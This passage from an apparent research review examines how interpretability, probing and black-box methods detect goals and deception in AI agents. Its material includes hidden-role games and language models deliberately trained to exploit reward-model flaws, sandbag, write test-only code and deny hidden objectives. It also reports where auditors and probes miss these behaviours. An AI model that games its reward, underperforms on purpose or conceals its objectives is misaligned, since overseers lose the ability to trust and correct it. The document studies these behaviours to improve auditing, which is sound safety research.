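The transformer's own weights stayed fixed. Switching on the matrices in the right order made the transformer act as an agent that pursued those subgoals. It had a high success rate even on subgoal sequences that were longer than those in training and in new orders.

The edits worked best in the middle layers, although the probes still worked well at the final layers. The researchers suggest that the later layers turn a subgoal into individual moves, so by then it may be too late to change the subgoal. An auditor whose edit fails at the layer with the highest probe score should therefore try earlier layers.

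The subgoals that the probes found belong to the agents in the records. The transformer infers them to predict those agents' actions, and, as in the board games, a probe may only be detecting a pattern in the past moves. The edits show that the transformer can turn a subgoal into a long series of suitable actions, but not that it has any goal of its own without edits.

Rajcic and Søgaard object that probing for goals assumes somebody can list them in advance. Kobayashi's team partly removed this assumption by training a second network to produce the matrices from unlabelled behaviour. The network learned to use one matrix for many steps before switching to another, and the matrices corresponded to meaningful subgoals. A similar method might help an auditor find a goal the builder had not listed, though a person would still have to work out what each matrix did.

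### Reading, redirecting and predicting

The success rates in these experiments can't be used to rank the tools, because each group of researchers counted something different.

| Experiment | What the researchers read | What counted as redirecting the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Maze network | The cheese's position | High probabilities for the moves towards a chosen square |
| Heist | The next object to collect | Collecting a different object first |
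| Sokoban, Bush and colleagues | Future moves of the agent and boxes | Solving the level by the longer route |
| Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues | The same | Making a different move at that step |
| Craftax | Intermediate goals, but no better than from the observation | Matching a retrained agent's score on a new reward |
| Kobayashi and colleagues | The current subgoal | Completing a whole sequence of subgoals |

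Reading is the weakest kind of success for a goal audit, because agents with different goals may track the same things. Redirecting shows that the edited part affects behaviour, but the edit may have changed a belief about the world, a route, a stage in a sequence or the strength of a reflex. To show that the edit changed a goal, researchers would need to check, as in the board games, that the goal changes while the agent's representation of the maze stays the same.

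Prediction comes closest to what an auditor needs, and it doesn't always require looking inside the network. Brown and Young needed only their agents' training histories, and *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* gives a simpler example. In 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, always predicting cheese would have been right 71.4% of the time. A simple classifier using three distances was right 82.4% of the time on mazes it hadn't trained on. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped predict the mouse's choice even after the researchers accounted for walking distance, so the mouse seems to be drawn to nearby cheese even when a wall is in the way.

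The cheese channels alone don't predict when the mouse will choose the corner, but three measurements from the picture predict it fairly well. Anyone who claims to have found this mouse's goals inside the network should therefore be able to predict its choice with more than 82.4% accuracy, not just more than 71.4%.

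## Testing tools on language-model agents in grid worlds and hidden-role games

The mouse and the Sokoban player got their goals from training, but a language model can get its goal from a prompt such as "reach the square marked G". The builder then doesn't need to train the model to have that goal. However, as with any goal supplied as an input, a tool may detect the instruction without revealing what the model pursues.

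### Walking to G

Arghal and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers. They drew each grid in text characters, explained the symbols, and told the model to get from A to G in as few steps as possible, choosing one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from empty rooms to dense mazes. The model attempted each grid ten times. The researchers used a search algorithm to find the shortest routes and counted a move as correct if it lay on one of them.

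The agent chose the right move 97.3% of the time in the smallest grids and 78.7% in the largest. Wall density mattered more, with accuracy falling from 100% in empty grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. One would expect this pattern from an agent heading for G with limited skill.

The researchers also reflected each grid, rotated it by 90 degrees, swapped its rows with its columns, and exchanged the start with the goal. These four changes keep the difficulty equal by preserving the grid's size, the amount of wall and the length of the best route. Arghal, Chen and colleagues explain in an earlier post, *Introducing Project Telos*, that the changes test whether an agent has confused the goal with a place, in which case it would keep walking to the goal's old position. None of the four changes made a statistically significant difference to performance.

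That result is weaker than it sounds, because a test for an average difference can miss a directional habit. An agent that tended to go up would do well when G was above the start and badly after the two were swapped. If G is above the start in half the original grids and below it in the other half, the gains and losses cancel. The absolute size of the change within each pair would be more informative. The high accuracy on small grids is better evidence against such a habit.

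Another set of grids contained a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached G in every run. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The agent still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. A third type of grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of those runs.

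Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instruction to reach G doesn't fully suppress this. If so, the key is the only thing in the study that the agent pursued without being told to. However, the prompt for these grids also explained how keys open doors, which may account for some of the attraction. The strength of the attraction is also uncertain, because some wrong moves would go towards the key by chance. The study doesn't report how often the agent took the same route with no key on it, which would be the natural comparison for the 67.3%. A builder could repeat the test with a meaningless symbol in place of the key and no mention of doors.

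### Reading the agent's map

To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, just before it began to reason. They trained a probe that takes these activations and the coordinates of one square and predicts whether that square is a wall, open floor, the agent or the goal. Applying the probe to every square produces a decoded map.

A nonlinear probe labelled about 70% of squares correctly, and 75.7% in 11-by-11 grids, where a linear probe labelled only 39.1% correctly. The nonlinear probe labelled the true goal square as the goal 83% to 99% of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it often gave neighbouring squares the same label. Its best single estimate of the goal's position was on average less than two steps off, even in the largest grids. It labelled walls less accurately than goals.

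Arghal and colleagues conclude from the gap between the probes that the model encodes the grid nonlinearly. But the design of the linear probe could have produced this gap by itself. For a square at (x, y), the probe's score for the label "goal" is

s(x, y) = a · h + bx + cy + d,

where h is the vector of activations and a, b, c and d are fixed by training. Comparing two squares in the same grid gives

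s(x₁, y₁) − s(x₂, y₂) = b(x₁ − x₂) + c(y₁ − y₂).

The activations don't affect how the probe ranks the squares, so the ranking is the same in every grid. The probe couldn't find the goal even if the activations stored the goal's coordinates in the simplest possible form. As with the black and white labels in Othello, finding the goal in this setup requires a multiplication that a linear probe can't do. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

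The results also depend on when the auditor reads the model's activations. The accuracy of the decoded map fell from 75% before the model reasoned to 60% afterwards. A second kind of probe predicts the agent's next ten moves, and its accuracy on the first move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. For sequences of five or more moves, the activations from before the reasoning worked better. An auditor should therefore use activations from before the model reasons to learn what the agent takes its surroundings to be, and those from afterwards to predict its next move.

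### A wrong belief or a different goal

Suppose the agent steps left when G is straight ahead. It may be pursuing something on the left, or it may have the wrong location for G. Behaviour alone often can't distinguish these explanations, but the decoded map can help. If the map has G on the left, the step was right given the agent's belief. If the map has both G and the walls in the correct places, a wrong belief can't explain the step, and poor planning or a different goal becomes more likely.

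Arghal and colleagues computed the best moves on each decoded map and checked the agent's mistakes against them. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the true grid were right on the decoded map. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in the densest mazes. They infer that the agent often fails because it represents the grid inaccurately, not because it isn't trying to reach G.

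The idea is good, but the 57.9% is hard to interpret without a chance level. Two of the four possible moves are often equally good, so a wrong move can easily fit a wrong map by luck. The researchers could estimate how often this happens by adding random errors of the same size to the true grids.

Some of the errors on the maps also appear to come from the probe. If a decoded map showed exactly what the agent believed, it should predict the agent's moves better than the true grid does. But in the small grids, the true grid accounted for 97.3% of moves and the decoded map for 90.1%, and in the largest the two were about equal. Depending on the grid's size, between 61% and 87% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right in the true grid. The researchers explain that picking one position for the goal discards the agent's uncertainty. When they allowed several candidate positions,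 the maps accounted for more moves than the true grid. But allowing more positions also lets more moves count as right, whatever the agent believes.

To test whether the agent uses the map at all, the team ran the model on pairs of 7-by-7 grids that differed only in the position of the agent or the goal, choosing pairs with different correct moves. They then copied activations from one run into the other. Copying them at all layers always changed the move, but copying them at a single layer never did in 456 attempts.

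Neither result settles whether the map that the probe reads guides the agent's moves. As in Othello-GPT, later layers may undo an edit to a single layer, here by using the grid in the prompt again. An edit to every layer replaces nearly everything the model has computed at that point in the text, so it is close to giving the model the other grid. Editing only the decoded position of G across several layers would be a more direct test.

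Even a successful edit of this kind wouldn't show that an auditor could discover a hidden goal. The prompt named G, and the researchers trained the probe to find the square marked G, so the study measures how well an agent pursues a stated goal. *Introducing Project Telos* describes how the method might be extended. If an agent that seems incompetent has a coherent internal record of its distance or direction to some other target, that would suggest it is pursuing that target. With decoded maps, an auditor could compute the best moves towards each object and see which object best explains the agent's mistakes. In the grids with a useless key, the key would probably explain them well.

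For now this works only when the agent can see the whole grid. When Arghal and colleagues hid the squares the agent hadn't yet seen, GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, also backtracked and revisited dead ends. These failures are one reason the main experiments showed the agent the whole grid.

### Games with secret roles

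In games such as Werewolf and Among Us, unlike in grid worlds, players have a reason to hide what they want. The program records each player's assigned role, movements and actions, so researchers can often check whether a player's statement is true.

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) presents a text version of the game of the same name. Five crewmates try to finish their tasks and vote out two impostors, who try to kill crewmates without being caught. In 2,054 games between 18 models, reasoning models were much better than the others at winning as impostors, but no better at catching impostors.

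The researchers then tested whether probes could detect deception in Microsoft's Phi-4. They defined a lie as a deliberately false statement, and deception as any statement or action meant to mislead, even a true statement. They had GPT-4o-mini score every step for lying and deception, based on the player's role, memory, thoughts and action, and used the scores as labels. They trained linear probes on a separate collection of honest and dishonest text, then applied them to the games. They report an AUROC of 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

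These high scores may not reflect deception itself, because the deception label almost coincides with the impostor label. An impostor's prompt identifies it as an impostor and lists all the impostors by name, so a probe could score very well by detecting the word "impostor". Golechha and Garriga-Alonso point out both the overlap and this possibility. They kept the prompts to the bare rules and examined the probe's scores word by word. The scores rose at signs of deceptive thinking, but also at harmless uses of words like "suspicion". A stronger check would compare impostors' lies only with impostors' true statements, since both come with the same prompt.

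### Lies without roles and roles without lies

An impostor that truthfully says it was in the electrical room isn't lying, though it may be deceiving everyone. A crewmate that misremembers who was there says something false without lying. A role-detection tool used to find lies will be wrong about both.

In hidden-role games, language-model agents often deceive without lying. Milkowski and Weninger (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, ran 1,100 games of Among Us with copies of Llama 3.2. Impostors mostly gave vague or hedged answers and rarely stated outright falsehoods, so a perfect lie detector would have missed most of their deception. *Lies We Can See* (2026) describes a three-dimensional version of the game in which players can also mislead each other without speaking.

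Asking the players to label their own statements doesn't help much either. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) had players in a Werewolf game report privately whether each of their statements was deceptive. Werewolves said yes for 56 of 74 statements (76%), and villagers, who are supposed to be honest, said yes for 107 of 150 (71%). The researchers think villagers counted hedging and cautious omissions as deception.

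Players' roles leave traces in what they say. *Tells of a Lying Machine* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 150 games of Chinese Werewolf between 12 models. It compared ordinary wolves with ordinary villagers, because players with special roles talk about different things. Without needing to know whether a statement was true, five language models identified the speaker's side from that statement alone 60.8% to 70.2% of the time, where chance is 50%.

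In another experiment, Cui and colleagues gave six models the same public conversation and asked for the next speech. Some prompts called the model a villager and told it to speak normally, while others called it a wolf but told it to speak as a villager would. Models called wolves used slightly more words expressing certainty (0.164 more dictionary matches per 100 words). Both the identity and the instruction changed, so we can't separate their effects. But the result suggests that a detector might pick up the word "wolf" in the prompt even when the model has been told to talk like a villager.

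### One question with a known answer

Testers can label lies clearly by asking a model a question whose true answer follows from its assigned role. DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Secret Agenda* with a game based on Secret Hitler, in which a hidden leader wins by getting elected. They wrote a transcript of the first five rounds and had the model play the leader in the sixth. Another player then asked it directly which party it belonged to.

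All 38 models lied at least once in the main version. This result doesn't measure how often they lie, because each model had only 2 to 30 trials, and more trials give more chances to lie. The prompt also included instructions to play "ruthlessly to win" and an explanation that nobody enforced the rule against lying. Even so, in a variant with teams called Truthers and Liars, Claude 3.7 Sonnet openly stated which team it was on at least once.

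DeLeeuw and colleagues used these lies to test sparse autoencoder features that other researchers had labelled automatically with a language model. In Gemma 2, most features labelled as related to deception stayed inactive while the model lied. In Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw's team turned more than 100 such features up or down, and the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas, so this kind of editing worked for some topics.

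Golechha and Garriga-Alonso got better detection results in Among Us, where a feature labelled as promoting honesty separated impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967, although this again tests detection of roles. When they tried to make impostors more honest by changing the top features, small changes had no effect and large ones produced nonsense. The features with promising labels gave no control over lying in either game.

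A test also needs evidence of what the speaker believes before it can label a false statement a lie. *MafiaScope* (2026) describes a system that questions each player separately after every public statement and keeps the answers out of the game, so that the questions don't affect later play. The system then compares the players' guesses about roles with the real roles. Mirakhor (2026) asked for players' beliefs at fixed points in more than 8,700 games of Among Us, partly to distinguish models that win by deceiving from models that win in other ways. These answers are still self-reports, but a player has less reason to lie when no opponent will see them.

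### From detecting lies to detecting goals

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, try to detect only "knowing falsehoods", statements the model believes to be false. They leave out intent and misleading truths. Their training set, FIBS, has 163,016 transcripts, some from games played with Golechha and Garriga-Alonso's software. In most of the others, a user asks the model a follow-up question, such as whether it answered accurately. Either answer may be true or false, but the label depends only on the second, so a model that lies and then admits it counts as honest. This makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising a dishonest character, which was the weakness of the Among Us labels.

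The researchers then used the probes on eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and to deny it. They asked each model about its real goal and about goals it didn't have. Every answer was a denial, so no one could tell from the words alone which were lies. The probes' AUROC was 0.904 to 0.997 for five models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last, which had learned to do badly at mathematics on purpose. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues, whose own probes had done little better than chance.

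A much simpler method did about as well as the probes. After each denial, the researchers asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying replies. The median AUROC over the eight models was 0.913 for this method and 0.908 for the strongest type of probe. The probes did show that the activations contained the information, but an auditor here would have learned little more from them than from asking the question and checking the output probabilities.

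An auditor can use a lie detector of this kind to identify a goal indirectly, by asking the model about every goal on a list and looking for the denial that the detector scores as false. This can miss a goal that nobody thought to list, and it depends on the model knowing its own goal. Hollinsworth and colleagues think that the model for which the detector's AUROC was 0.63 may not have believed that it had a goal. When they put an example of the model's hidden behaviour in the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93.

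The eighth model shows a related problem. When its prompt identifies the user as an enterprise customer, it steers questions about renting computer chips towards a fictional company called Bird Labs. When the prompt identifies the user as being on the free tier, it behaves like the original model. At a threshold that wrongly flags 2% of honest denials, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials to enterprise customers, but flagged only 2% of the same denials to free users. One reading is that the model doesn't believe it has the goal when it plays the free-tier assistant. An auditor who asked as a free user would have found nothing, even though the training for the goal was still in the weights.

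### Is an assigned role a goal?

An impostor's role arguably counts as a goal, because the model plans around it for many turns, chooses different means as circumstances change, and hides it from the other players. In the reasoning that DeLeeuw and colleagues recorded, models worked out what to say to get elected. Assuming that a model's goal is to win would help someone predict its moves during the game.

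But the role came from a sentence in the prompt, and a different sentence would have made the same model play for the other side. A goal learned in training would persist when the prompt changed, even if no text mentioned it. The model also has no obvious reason to hide its role from an auditor, since the auditor isn't a player and the researchers assigned the role. A tool that finds impostors may therefore fail on a model that learned its goal in training and has also learned to deny it.

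The distinction isn't perfectly sharp. The Bird Labs goal came from training, but the model pursues it only when the prompt contains the right words. The agent's attraction to keys in the grids is closer to a learned goal in that the agent wasn't told to seek them, but it seems too weak and narrow to explain most of what the agent does. Asking how much of the behaviour persists when the instructions change may be more useful than deciding whether a model "really" has a goal.

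A small change to the rules of hidden-role games could show whether a probe detects a player's aim or only the name of its role. In half the games, the builder could swap the names, so that "impostor" means a player who wins by finishing tasks and "crewmate" means one who wins by killing. If the probe's output still matches the players' aims after the swap, it is at least detecting what they are trying to do. To test for a learned goal, the builder would train some players to help the killers win whatever their prompt says, and give them the same prompts as ordinary players. An auditor who could pick out the trained players would have detected something that isn't in the prompt.

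## Auditing games on language models with implanted objectives

Researchers have trained language models to pursue a hidden objective that no prompt mentions, then challenged auditors to find it. These models answer ordinary chat questions instead of moving through a maze, so no program records the complete state of a world. Auditors' answers are judged against what the builders meant to implant, and that standard is only as reliable as the builders' checks that the training worked.

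### A model that plays to its grader

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an auditing game run at the AI company Anthropic. The researchers set out to build a chatbot whose objective is to do whatever it believes reward models rate highly. A reward model is a second network that has learned to imitate human ratings, and developers often train chatbots on its scores. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot that knew about these mistakes could get high scores with answers its users wouldn't want.

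The researchers first invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate, however unsuitable, and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. A language model then wrote paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs that treated these flaws as real and credited their discovery to a fictional Oxford study. Training Claude 3.5 Haiku on these documents taught it about the flaws without rewarding it for exploiting them. The researchers then used example answers and reinforcement learning to train the model to exploit 47 of the flaws. They removed any example in which one of the other five could have applied.

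Those five flaws do the job of distinguishing levels. A model that had only picked up 47 habits would have no reason to show the other five, but a model that aims to please reward models would. For each flaw, the researchers calculated

exploitation rate = (answers that exploit the flaw) / (answers where the flaw could apply).

The rate rose for the held-out flaws as well as the trained ones. In a second test, the model read several news articles, one of which reported a new flaw, such as a preference for code blocks, and then answered a question about a different article. The trained model was more likely to add a pointless code block when the article attributed this preference to reward models than when it attributed it to another group, such as mathematicians. Models that had not been trained on the invented documents showed this behaviour much less.

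Marks and colleagues say that a model has an objective if its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that objective across many settings, including new ones. This is the same kind of behavioural claim that a builder can certify for a mouse in a maze. The definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally.

The last step trained the model to conceal its objective. One of the 52 flaws was that reward models severely punish any admission that flawed training affects a chatbot's behaviour. The reinforcement learning also included questions designed to get the model to confess.

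### Four teams and one shortcut

Four teams who knew nothing about the training then investigated the model. They first looked for anything concerning. Later they had to explain one of the held-out flaws, the model's habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. A team succeeded if it traced the habit to the model's beliefs about reward models and listed more than 90% of the flaws.

Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data, including 4.5 million sequences of general text. They did not know that 0.01% of those sequences contained the invented documents. The fourth team worked outside Anthropic and could only send the model prompts.

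| Team | Access | Route to the answer | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | A sparse autoencoder feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Odd behaviours and prefilled answers, then a sparse autoencoder feature | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled answers, which suggested keywords to search for | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | None found | More than 70 |

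One researcher found Team 1's solution after entering the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors." The researcher looked through almost 200 of the features most active on the sentence's last character and found one whose strongest examples were the invented documents.

Team 3 wrote the beginning of the model's answer as a private note about what it should remember not to mention, then let the model continue. Some of the hundreds of continuations the team collected mentioned reward models or an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those words when it found the documents by luck, while searching for a fictional person's name that the document-writing model had used repeatedly.

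Team 4 noticed that the model rated itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, but the team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours and never found their cause.

Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, so the table does not show that auditors need white-box access. Team 3 did have the training data, which Team 4 lacked, and that data contained a written description of the secret. Team 1's time of 1.5 hours is the time of the fastest person in a larger group. The organisers had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, and split it in two only after one member solved the game before most of the others were awake.

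The organisers later found that semantic search, which takes little compute, could have replaced Team 1's autoencoder. It turns each text into a list of numbers and ranks the texts by their similarity to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, it ranked one of the invented documents 20th. Semantic search doesn't use the audited model, so the autoencoder feature may also have been responding only to the topic of the sentence.

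Further tests were more favourable to the autoencoder. The same kind of feature was active when the model read a conversation showing one of the trained behaviours, such as a recipe containing chocolate. Semantic search usually failed on such examples, because a recipe doesn't resemble a document about reward models. The researchers also found that 83 features were active more than 90% of the time on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and two of these concerned the flaws. These results suggest that the features reveal something the model has learned, but the people who chose the tests already knew the implanted objective.

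The explicit documents probably made the game easier for everyone. When the researchers had the model continue a text about "the assistant" and its strange behaviour, 11.4% of the continuations revealed the flaws. Even with an empty prompt, 2.4% of the model's texts did. A goal that emerged by itself in training might not be written down anywhere.

People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but an AI investigator can start fresh each time. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, also from 2025, an investigator with chat, data-search and interpretability tools solved this game in 13% of its runs. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Combining the findings of many parallel runs raised the success rate to 42%.

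### The open replication

Anthropic hadn't released the weights of its model, so other researchers couldn't test their tools on it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt it from Llama 3.3 70B, whose weights are public, and released the result with its training data. They used the same invented documents but simplified the later stages, replacing reinforcement learning with training on pairs of answers, in which the model learned to prefer the one that exploited more flaws. The model also exploited the five held-out flaws. A version that only imitated high-scoring answers generalised less well.

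The model concealed its secret better here than in the original. When it continued a text about the assistant, it almost never revealed the secret. An automated interrogator also extracted almost nothing from the model, even when it was told what to ask about.

Sheshadri and colleagues then tried a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the ordinary Llama model. One feature was active both on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a flaw, such as by quoting a country's population for no reason or recommending a film. But in the ordinary model the feature responds to chemistry, technology and machine learning, so an auditor might have dismissed it as irrelevant. The researchers didn't run a blind game, and they don't know whether the feature would have helped an auditor.

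The public weights also let others try new methods. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the replica with the model it came from. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score. For each token v and context x, the method calculates

Δᵛ(x) = ℓᵛ_new(x) − ℓᵛ_old(x),

where ℓ is the score before its conversion into a probability. It then counts which tokens are most often among the 100 or so with the largest increases. The input can be ordinary web text that has nothing to do with the secret. Near the top of the list for the replica were "AI", "Kotlin", "chocolate" and "aluminum", and the listed tokens related to at least a third of the 52 flaws.

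This is a lot of information from a single pass, but the people who matched the words to the flaws already had the list of flaws. Any auditor would wonder about "chocolate", but "tech" and "math" look like discoveries only to someone who knows that some of the flaws involve technology and mathematics. The method also requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have.

Auditors who interrogate a model also need to question the original model as a control. When Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary Llama 3.3 70B 22 yes-or-no questions, it gave false confessions in response to 4 of them, including that it had a hidden objective.

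### Fifty-six models and an AI investigator

An audit of one model can't show how often a method works, so *AuditBench* covers 14 behaviours. These include flattering every user, slanting policy discussions towards Russia's interests, giving Anthropic's researchers nothing but praise, and writing programs that handle only the test cases while presenting them as complete solutions. The developers implanted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on conversations that demonstrate it and others on documents that describe it. They also used two methods to train the models not to confess, which makes 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

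Without concealment training, the models that had learned from documents confessed in response to about 51% of test prompts, and the models that had learned from conversations confessed in response to about 9%. After the stronger form of concealment training, the rates were about 2% and 1%, respectively.

The investigator is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can always chat with the target, and in each condition it gets one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submits its ten guesses, which another language model grades.

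| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat alone | 35.5% |
| Chat and summaries from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and answers steered towards honesty | 22.3% |
| Chat and batches of prefilled answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and batches of messages written as the user | 53.2% |
| Chat and batches of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

The last three tools are black-box. For each, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, runs them and returns the results. When the investigator had to write its own prompts for the same three techniques, it succeeded 34.5% to 35.0% of the time, no better than with chat alone, so the improvement came from the helper's many varied prompts. The improvement was concentrated in the models trained on documents, which is one sign of how much such results depend on the way the models were made.

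Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate activations into predicted words, provided little benefit overall, though they helped in particular cases. In one version of a model that was sceptical about laws to regulate AI, the investigator found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, whose features pointed to regulation and governance. With batches of plain text, the investigator found it in 15 of 16.

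The best way to expose the model that favours Anthropic's researchers was to use a tool that had it write the user's side of a conversation. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then made the same claim in its own messages, saw that the model praised it more, and compared these replies with those to researchers from other companies. None of the white-box tools helped with this behaviour.

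These success rates assume that every model has its listed behaviour. The developers checked only that each one showed it more often than the untrained Llama model, which is a weak requirement. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports a stricter check on 13 of the smaller versions, built on Qwen3-14B. A model passed if it showed its behaviour in more than half of its responses to prompts designed to trigger it, and if the lower end of the 95% interval for its lead over the ordinary Qwen model was above 20 percentage points. The researchers fixed both thresholds in advance, and only 7 of the 13 models passed. This doesn't overturn the figures in the table, which come from the larger Llama versions, but it would be useful to run the same check on those models.

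### From evidence to an answer

A tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator. To study this, *AuditBench* tested each tool's output separately. In one test, a language model saw the output and made ten guesses, with no chance to investigate further. In another, a judge that knew the hidden behaviour decided whether each piece of output was strong evidence for it. Several tools that did well in these tests failed to improve the full audits. *AuditBench* calls this the tool-to-agent gap and describes three causes.

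First, investigators neglect good tools. In two thirds of the runs where the investigator could have the model continue plain text, the investigator never did. When it prefilled the model's answers, it often supplied an opening that the model would probably have written anyway.

Noise is the second cause. Steering a model towards honesty often made it claim faults it didn't have, and the investigator followed these false leads. Petri also distracted investigators, because its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage. Investigators that read its summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone. They did better at finding the model that gives in to users who are wrong (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17), but worse at finding the one that withholds information to protect animals (37, compared with 60).

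The third cause is that the right hypothesis is hard to form. For the model that writes programs only for the test cases, the autoencoder features included one for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The investigator responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code, and never tried a problem that had no honest solution. In another case, the summaries explicitly described the model becoming more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and the investigator mistook this for sycophancy.

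Part of the gap may come from how the developers measured the evidence. A judge that knows the answer can recognize that a feature about programming competitions is relevant, while an investigator has no reason to single it out from many others. The test with ten blind guesses is fairer for that reason. The gap may also shrink with stronger investigators, as the developers suggest.

### When harmless models look guilty

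Unlike *AuditBench*, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* includes harmless models, and they accounted for most of the errors in the main game. The auditors classified only one of that game's five models correctly. They missed one of the two that were deliberately underperforming and accused all three harmless ones, including a copy of their trusted reference model with extra layers that did nothing. When allowed to train the models, the auditors classified two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been deliberately underperforming. Activation probes correctly flagged one underperforming model, but they also responded to harmless quirks of style, and the auditors didn't trust them enough to rely on them. An easier practice game, in which the harmless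 models had no such quirks, produced no false alarms. One team of auditors and ten models are too few to estimate error rates, but the contrast suggests that a test whose harmless models have no quirks would overstate auditors' accuracy.

### An exact rule to find

In these games, someone has to judge whether a description such as "biased towards Russia" is close enough to the answer key. *Pando* removes that judgement by implanting a rule that code can check. Each model receives ten facts about a case and answers yes or no. The case is a car that someone might buy in one scenario, and a request that an AI system might handle in violation of a safety policy in another. The rule is a randomly generated decision tree that uses between one and four of the facts. A tree that uses three might output "yes" if oversight is low, logging is off and the estimated risk is above 70.

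The researchers trained a small model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, on 100,000 cases for each tree, and kept it only if it followed the tree on more than 95% of new cases. They made 20 models for each combination of four tree sizes, three scenarios and three kinds of explanation, or 720 in all.

The explanations are the most original part of the design, and they let the builders control how much an auditor can learn just by asking. Some models learned to follow their answer with the true reason, others learned to give a confident false reason that cited only facts the tree doesn't use, and a third group learned to answer without explanation. At test time, the auditor can ask for a reason by starting the model's answer with "yes, because" or "no, because".

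This control addresses the elicitation confounder, because a tool deserves no credit for finding a rule that the model would have stated if asked. *Pando*'s theorem puts a number on the most a tool can add. Let X be a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Let D be the ten questions and answers that the auditor has seen, V the model's explanation, and W the tool's output. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, then

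0 ≤ Acc*(D,V,W) − Acc*(D,V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D,V,X)).

I(Y; W | D,V,X) is the conditional mutual information. It measures how much W reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already has D, V and X. To see why the result holds, suppose the probability of "yes" is q without the tool and p with it. The best predictor is right with probability max(q, 1 − q) without the tool and max(p, 1 − p) with it, so the gain is at most |p − q|. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of |p − q| is at most the square root in the formula.

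If the tool's output contains nothing new about the answer, both I and the possible gain are zero. The limit on the gain rises quickly as I increases from zero. An evenly balanced yes-or-no answer contains 0.69 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). A tool that supplies 0.005 nats, less than a hundredth of that, could produce a gain of up to 5 percentage points.

In the experiments, GPT-5.1 read the ten questions and answers, with or without the output of one tool, and wrote a rule. GPT-4.1 then applied the rule to 90 further cases. The table shows how often its predictions matched the model's actual answers.

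| Evidence besides the ten answers | No explanation | True explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

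When the models explained themselves truthfully, asking them worked better than any white-box tool. When the explanation was missing or false, only gradient-based methods helped, by about 3 to 5 points. A gradient measures how much the balance between "yes" and "no" would shift if the representation of one fact changed slightly. Relevance patching refines the same idea.

The researchers also examined why the other tools failed. Each tool gives every fact a score, and they measured how much of the variation in those scores depended on whether the fact was in the tree. The share was 56% for relevance patching, 19% for plain gradients and 2% for the logit lens. For the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. It was mostly detecting that the case mentioned a colour, for example, whether or not colour affected the decision.

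The accuracies understate how well relevance patching found the relevant facts. With no explanation available, it raised the F₁ score for naming those facts from 61.6% to 78.4%. But an auditor who knows that risk matters still needs the threshold to predict an answer. With trees that used four facts, every method was right only 57% to 61% of the time.

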